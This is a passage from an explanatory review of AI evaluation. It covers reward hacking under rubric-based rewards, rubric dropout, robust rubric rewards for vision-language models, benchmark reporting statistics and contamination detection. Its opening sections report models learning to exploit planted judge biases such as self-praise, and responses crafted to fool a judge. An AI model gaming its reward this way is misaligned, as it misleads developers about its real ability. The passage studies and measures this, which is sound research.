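Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues defined its start as the step where the biased reward had clearly moved away from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The gap between the two rewards is half the share of answers with the feature, so this definition does not require the clean score to fall.

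| Tasks | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature is in good and bad answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is 1 if the feature is equally common in both, and lower if it is more common in bad answers. For instance, a feature in 10% of good answers and 18% of bad ones has an odds ratio of about 0.5. When the ratio is below 1, training on the clean score discourages the feature at first, which may explain why the model took longer to exploit it.

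With only six runs, this pattern is likely but not certain. How often the model uses a feature at the start of training probably matters too. Wang and colleagues suggest that hacking did not occur in two of the runs because blessings are rare in instruction-following tasks and the planted format is rare in medical answers.

Once hacking began, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in all but one run. The exception was the run involving the format, which the small model had trouble producing. Even when asked for it directly, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

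The damage from reward hacking to real ability varied. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. It still improved slightly when the reward favored blessings (43.2) or certain words (44.4), but fell to 36.1 when the reward favored self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also gave the training logs, without the clean scores or the planted bias, to an agent that could search and analyse them. The agent's best version placed the start of hacking an average of 20 steps from the reference point. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, each missed three of the six cases.

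### Dropping criteria during training

If a model earns the same points for the same trick at every step, it will soon learn the trick. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make such tricks less dependable by leaving out some of the criteria at random:

1. For each question, drop about 30% or 50% of the criteria, but keep at least three.
2. Score all 16 of the model's answers to that question on the criteria that remain.
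3. Update the model, and choose a new selection at the next step.
4. Use the full rubric for every evaluation.

All 16 answers must be scored on the same selection of criteria because training compares them with one another. If one answer were scored only on easy criteria and another only on hard ones, their scores would not show which was better.

Yang and colleagues trained text-only Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also judged answers to questions from other datasets. These are its scores for the 8B model, with "late" meaning the average over steps 400 to 600:

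| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the model's peak performance, but it slowed the later decline. On the scientific questions, the model trained with half the criteria dropped still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 for the model trained on full rubrics. A developer who can regularly check the model with a stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak, so dropping criteria is more useful to someone who cannot tell when the peak has passed.

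Almost all the results come from single runs. The only repeated setting trained the 4B model on medical questions with about half the criteria dropped. Its late score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for the model trained on full rubrics. The paper's main comparison uses the better run and reports a gain of 3 points, but the other run shows no gain. The 7-point gain on scientific questions is less likely to be due to chance, but more runs are needed to confirm the smaller medical gains.

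Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, such as "says that the car is red" and "gives the car's colour correctly". If each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that groups similar criteria and drops them together. The reported late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with independent dropping. The largest gain again comes from the 4B medical model, but in the earlier pair of runs with that model, grouped dropping scored lower than independent dropping (25.1 versus 26.2).

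### How far the text results apply to images

None of these three studies trained a model on images. Some of their findings should still apply to VLMs, because a judge that compares a description with written criteria does the same task whether the text describes a disease or a photograph. In both cases, it can give credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion. A VLM could also learn to praise its own answer or to include every detail that a rubric might reward.

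The studies don't show how often a VLM would learn to invent visual details, or whether a judge would catch them. A text-only judge can draw on its training to reject a false medical claim, but it can't check whether a particular refrigerator has a drawing on it. Invented details may therefore be harder to catch in a VLM's answers than in a language model's. Someone could test this by training a VLM on *PerceptionRubrics*-style criteria and counting the false claims in its descriptions before and after.

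### Training a vision-language model on rubrics

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on rubrics with a method called RLR³, which is designed to leave the judge as little to decide as possible. Suppose a model is shown a station departure board and asked, "When does the next train to Leeds leave, and why is it late?" The correct answer is that it leaves at 14:35 and is late because of a signal failure.

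1. **Write the rubric.** Several strong models propose criteria for the question, and a further step merges them. Each criterion has a weight and is either essential, like the departure time, or additional, like a mention of the platform.
2. **Choose how to check each criterion.** A time, a number, a piece of text or a box around an object can go to a fixed program. A criterion that depends on meaning, such as the reason for the delay, goes to a judge.
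3. **Extract the values.** A language model finds the departure time in the VLM's response. It sees the question, the response and the criterion, but neither the image nor the correct time. If the response says 14:53, the extractor should return 14:53. An extractor that knew the correct time might return 14:35 by mistake.
4. **Compare the values.** The program checks 14:53 against 14:35 and rejects it.
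5. **Judge the rest.** The same language model compares the stated reason with the reference text and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. It does not see the image, because it might then work out the answer and credit the response for something it never said.
6. **Combine the scores, essential criteria first.** The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of all the scores. Endless repetition, mixed languages and overlong responses also reduce it to zero.

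The extractor may only report a value from the response. Yu and colleagues do not allow a criterion such as "correctly says that the man in the red hat is left of the bicycle" to become a yes-or-no value for the program, because the extractor would then decide whether the response meets the criterion, and the fixed check would add nothing.

Before combining the scores, the method spreads out any that are close together. If three responses copy a sign with 92%, 95% and 98% accuracy, and the pass mark is 50%, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This gives training a clearer signal about which response is best. It also makes each response's reward depend on the other responses. A response that copies two essential signs with 95% accuracy gets zero if another response does better on each, because it then counts as only partly correct on both.

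Yu and colleagues also trained the language model that does the extracting and judging. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, and the share of responses for which it got every criterion right rose from 51.9% to 87.3%. The verdicts counted as correct came from a vote among stronger models, so any mistakes those models share would not show up.

### Benchmark gains and undeserved credit

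For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained the same VLM on questions from the same three sources, but with a fixed check of the final answer. The original model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmark scores.

| Training questions | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

The rubric reward led to higher average scores on all three training sets, but not to higher scores on every benchmark. After training on ViRL, the model scored 93.2 on CountBenchQA, a counting test, with rubrics and 87.3 without them. After training on DeepVision, it scored 76.4 on DynaMath with rubrics and 80.0 without them. The average advantage was largest after training on OpenMMR, although Yu and colleagues describe it as smaller there than on the other two sets and suggest that OpenMMR's visual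 puzzles are the reason.

The absolute scores are probably a little too high, because Yu and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps for 1,000 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same benchmarks. They chose from ten versions for both methods, so this should not favour either much, but it adds uncertainty to differences of about one point. The rubrics also contained information from stronger models that the final-answer reward lacked, so some of the gain may come from that information rather than from the way the method checks answers.

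To test how easily the reward could go wrong, Yu and colleagues had a language model construct 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds. The table shows how often the reward model gave credit it should have withheld:

| Version of the reward | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
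| Correct values visible | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No fixed check | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Every change made the reward easier to fool, though some of the differences were small. All four versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so a designer who tested only on those responses would have seen no reason to prefer one over another. Even the best version gave undeserved credit in 18% of the cases written to fool it.

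This test measures the reward model, not the trained VLM. The main results show that the VLM improved on benchmarks, but not how often it received undeserved rewards. The gains are still indirect evidence against widespread hacking, since tricks that work only on the reward model should not raise scores on separate benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly check the final answer, and neither they nor the reward compares the rest of a response with the image, so the VLM could have learned, for example, to give the right departure time and invent the platform number.

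## Running the benchmark and reporting the score

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores, because the questions and answer key don't specify many of the settings. Each evaluator has to choose the prompt, the image size, how long the model can reason and which tools it can use.

Two testing companies, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, have published leaderboards for MMMU-Pro, the exam-style benchmark whose makers filtered it with text-only models. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* page with 90.64%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 89.88%. Vals AI now marks the benchmark as archived and no longer runs new models on it. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page with 89% each, and Gemini 4 Argon had 88%.

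### Why the figures differ

The name MMMU-Pro covers several tests. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) added answer options to the original questions and also introduced a version in which the question appears inside the image. Vals AI uses the questions with four options. Artificial Analysis uses ten, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The two companies also use different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

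| Setting | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 4 | 10 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 without reasoning, usually 0.6 with it |
| Output limit without reasoning | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Output limit with reasoning | 16,384 tokens | The developer's maximum |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 |

The number of options alone could explain the gap between the top scores. With the earlier correction for guessing, 90.64% on four options becomes 87.5%, and 89% on ten options becomes 87.8%. The leaders are also different models, so readers cannot tell from the two pages whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better or worse than Claude Fable 5.1.

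Scores for the same model can be much further apart. Vals AI lists GPT-5.1 at 83.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 81.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 87.5%, about 7 to 13 points above the scores Asadi and colleagues measured with images. Differences in prompts, model versions and answer extraction may all have contributed. These gaps are far larger than those between leading models on either page.

### Settings that move a score

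More reasoning usually raises a model's score, but the gain varies widely. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 81.1% to 83.0% with more reasoning, and Grok 4 Fast rose from 63.4% to 72.8%.

A limit on output tokens can lower a model's score. If a model would answer 90% of the questions correctly but runs out of tokens on a random 5% of them before giving a letter, it scores 85.5%. Problems like this probably explain some very low scores. Vals AI lists Qwen 3.5 Plus at 22.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash has 81.9%. An evaluator who sees such a result should read a sample of the responses before publishing the score.

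Image size matters most for small print. For GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, Artificial Analysis turns each page into an image at 150 dots per inch, or 72 when a model or its provider cannot accept that much data. At 72, a letter 2 mm high is about 6 pixels high instead of 12. Where a provider limits the number of images, Artificial Analysis also combines several pages into one image. Every model also receives the extracted text, so the lost detail matters less here than it would for a chart whose labels are not in that text.

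Tools can change what a benchmark measures. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) takes 161 questions about scientific images from Handshake AI's VIALS benchmark. In Handshake AI's one-shot test, a model sees the images and answers without tools. Artificial Analysis lets it run code on the image files, so even a model that cannot accept images can attempt the questions by writing programs that measure pixels or extract text. A good score would therefore reflect programming as well as vision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59% on *VIALS-AA*, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question.

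The software that connects a model to its task, called a harness, can matter even more. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a provider-specific one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Comparisons within one table can be uneven too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional tasks. OpenAI's score covered 122 tasks and Claude's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. To close the gap, Claude would have needed to average about 75 points more on those nine than on the rest, so the exclusion probably did not determine which model scored higher. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings, whose effect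 is harder to estimate.

### How large a lead has to be

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designer could have asked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 90% on 1,730 questions has a standard error (the score's standard deviation) of 0.72 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far, or about 1.4 points, either way. Vals AI gives a standard deviation of about 1 point, which fits a model scoring around 75%. Claude Fable 5.1's interval runs from 89.3% to 92.0% and Claude Opus 5's from 88.5% to 91.3%.

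Overlapping intervals do not settle whether the lead is real, because both models answered the same questions. If a set happens to be easy, both scores rise, and the difference between them changes less. A comparison question by question removes this shared part. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the first model got right, and $c$ the number that only the second got right. The standard error of the lead is then

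$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{lead}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The percentages imply that Claude Fable 5.1 got 1,568 questions right and Claude Opus 5 got 1,555, a lead of 13 questions or 0.75 points. The totals do not reveal how often the two disagreed, so the splits below are invented:

| Only Fable 5.1 right | Only Opus 5 right | 95% interval for the lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
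| 158 | 145 | −1.2 to +2.7 |
| 58 | 45 | −0.4 to +1.9 |
| 23 | 10 | +0.1 to +1.4 |

The top row roughly describes the case where the two models' errors are unrelated. Two models from one developer probably share many errors, so a lower row is likely to apply, but checking whether the lead is more than noise requires the saved answers. If the evaluator publishes them, anyone can do the calculation.

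Running the same questions again reduces uncertainty less than adding new ones. Suppose a model always gets 85% of the questions right, always gets 5% wrong, and gets the other 10% right half the time, so it averages 90%. Running the test five times instead of once only narrows the confidence interval from ±1.4 points to about ±1.25, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test.

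Repeated runs do show how consistent a model is. The same model would answer 94% of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts, but only 86% correctly all three times. Artificial Analysis uses the stricter measure as its main score for VIALS-AA, where Gemini 4 Carbon passed 103 of the 161 questions and GPT-6 Astra passed 101. Because the benchmark has so few questions, each score has a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points.

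These intervals do not account for systematic errors, such as a faulty answer key or the inflated score that results from publishing only the best of many variants.

### When images or questions leak into training

Contamination is harder to define for images than for text, because the parts of an item can leak separately. A developer may train on the image, question and answer together, on the question alone, or on the image with a caption from the web. For example, a test photograph of a bridge may also appear on a travel site with the city's name. A model that memorized the caption could easily answer a new question asking for the city, but it would still need the image to answer how many cars are on the bridge, unless the caption mentioned them.

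Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched for shared images across 20 parts of seven datasets, including ImageNet and COCO, by turning every image into a vector and comparing the vectors. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical ones up to 7%, for a total of up to 10%. In tests of classification and image retrieval, leaked images mostly raised scores, but sometimes lowered them when an image had a different label in training.

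The search probably missed some copies. When Ramos and colleagues tested it on images they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed, it detected only 16% of them at the looser threshold.

A search for leaked test images can also turn up false matches. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from published articles. One image encoder found an extremely close match for 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE benchmark, but a more discriminating encoder found one for only 4.2%. Xu and colleagues inspected the 20 most strictly selected cases by eye. In nearly all of them, the two images were the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients.

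They also looked for signs that models had trained on the questions, using a permutation test like the one in the MMStar audit. They shuffled the questions 10,000 times and counted how often a model assigned the benchmark's answers at least as high a probability as in the published order.

A model that was not trained on a benchmark file should not favor the file's published order over a shuffled one. For Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, only about four of the 10,000 shuffles scored as well as the published order. The preference disappeared when Xu and colleagues replaced the published order with an arbitrary one. It was also absent in BLIP-2, an older general model that is unlikely to have trained on medical questions. On another benchmark, PathVQA, BLIP-2 showed the same preference as a newer model, probably because of how the file groups its questions. Without BLIP-2 as a comparison, that result would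 have looked like contamination.

Two other detectors, which look for questions that are suspiciously easy for a model, also gave positive results for BLIP-2. Xu and colleagues advise against using either alone. The order test needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and it may miss a model whose developer shuffled the data before training. It also does not measure how many points the exposure added to the score.

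### Testing detectors on models known to be contaminated

In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided the uncertainty about training data by deliberately contaminating models. They trained two open VLMs on the questions and answers of MMStar and of RealWorldQA, a set of everyday photographs. They then altered the test images so that a different option became correct. For example, they used an image generator to redraw a photograph of a road with the speed limit on its sign changed from 35 to 45. People discarded the images that did not clearly support the new answer, which left 495 of MMStar's 1,500 questions.

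| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before contamination | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, after three passes through the test | 54.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before contamination | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after three passes through the test | 99.0% | 56.0% |

Every contaminated model did worse on the altered images, while the uncontaminated models did better, partly because the generator often made the important detail larger and clearer.

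Blind tests and circular evaluation were less reliable at detecting contamination. In one version of LLaVA, contamination raised the score with images from 37.8% to 50.7% but lowered the blind score, without images, from 19.4% to 8.7%. An auditor who expected memorised questions to raise the blind score would have judged this model clean. Circular evaluation lowered the contaminated Qwen2-VL's score by 6.3 points and the clean one's by 6.1.

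Testing with altered images may still miss light contamination. Park and colleagues flag a model only if it scores lower on the altered images than on the originals, but clean LLaVA scored 31.5 points higher on them. A contaminated copy could lose most of that gain and still pass. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed RealWorldQA into 665,000 training examples and trained LLaVA on the mixture once. The model scored 51.8% on the original images and 50.0% on the altered ones, a difference of 8 questions out of 440. The clean model scored 52.1% on the originals, so this leak had not inflated the result.

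A designer can combine several precautions:

| Precaution | What it can reveal or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string, a unique piece of text in every benchmark file | Lets developers filter the files out, and a model that can repeat the string has probably seen one | Screenshots and copies without the string |
| Private test set | Keeps the questions out of public web data | Training on similar questions, and leaks during testing |
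| Fresh questions | A drop in score may indicate memorisation | The new questions may simply be harder |
| Altered images | Shows whether a model repeats old answers | Light contamination, and leaks of images it no longer resembles |

There also need to be enough fresh questions. If a model answers about 90% of 1,730 old questions correctly, a drop of less than 3 points on 500 new ones could be chance. If several models drop by similar amounts, including some released before the old questions were, the new set is probably harder.

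Xu and colleagues describe another method, DyePack, which plants special samples in the test set and checks whether models react to them. The samples must be added before release, so the method cannot help a benchmark that is already public.

### Private and public questions

Keeping questions private makes it harder to train on them directly, but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Researchers could correct POPE and audit MMStar because anyone could download the data. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) has 200 private tasks in which agents work from material such as architectural drawings and clinical scans. Google DeepMind wrote the tasks, Artificial Analysis runs them, and a judge model grades the results against about 70 criteria per task. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 57%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 54%. The ranking shows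 no obvious favouritism towards Google, but readers cannot check whether the tasks resemble Google's training data or whether the criteria are right.

To test a commercial model on private questions, an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers, so the questions do not stay entirely private. Scale AI's *SEAL LLM Leaderboards* therefore feature a model only if its developer is encountering the prompts for the first time. This protects the result, but the developer's next model needs new prompts.

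A sensible compromise is to publish a random sample of the questions and keep the rest private. Outsiders can audit the public questions and estimate how many errors the whole benchmark contains. Both parts should be equally hard, so if a model does much better on the public part, memorisation is a likely explanation. Independent reviewers could check the private part under a confidentiality agreement.

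### When a benchmark stops being useful

Vals AI archived MMMU-Pro because of saturation. The top 16 entries on its page are within 3.3 points of one another, so small differences in settings or luck can reorder them. Vals AI also says that leading models have slightly passed the best human experts, but the experts' score of 88.6% comes from research on the original MMMU, which has a different selection of questions, so the comparison is loose.

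Models can saturate a benchmark without having mastered the subject. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, while one that has memorised the answer key scores 100%. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 answer keys in AA-LCR, its 100-question test of long documents. If all 16 old keys had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 84%.

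The size of this problem in MMMU-Pro is unclear. DatologyAI's judge, which may have been too strict, rejected 420 of its questions and left 1,310. Claude Fable 5.1 matched the official answer on 1,568, so at least 258 of its matches were on rejected questions. Where the judge was right to reject a question, the match may have come from a lucky guess, the same mistake as in the answer key, or training data that included the key. People would have to examine the rejected questions that the model matched and the 162 questions that it missed to find out how much room for improvement is left.

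A designer who retires a benchmark should keep the old results available and give any corrected version a new version number. Artificial Analysis warns, for instance, that scores on the corrected AA-LCR are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Evaluators can still use an old benchmark that no longer separates the leading models to check that a new model has not lost an ability.

### What to report

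A short table is enough to let readers interpret a score. The entries here are for an invented model on MMMU-Pro:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score with images | 90.0%, with a 95% interval of 88.6–91.4% |
| Score without images | 48.0%, counting refusals (6% of responses) as wrong |
| Format | All 1,730 questions, four options, one attempt each |
| Settings | Published prompt, original image size, high reasoning effort, limit of 32,000 tokens |
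| Judge | None: a program reads the final letter, and 0.4% of answers were unreadable and counted as wrong |
| Tools | None |
| Variants tried | Six versions of the model, with the best one reported |
| Training on similar data | 20,000 exam questions with diagrams; a search found 12 test images among them |
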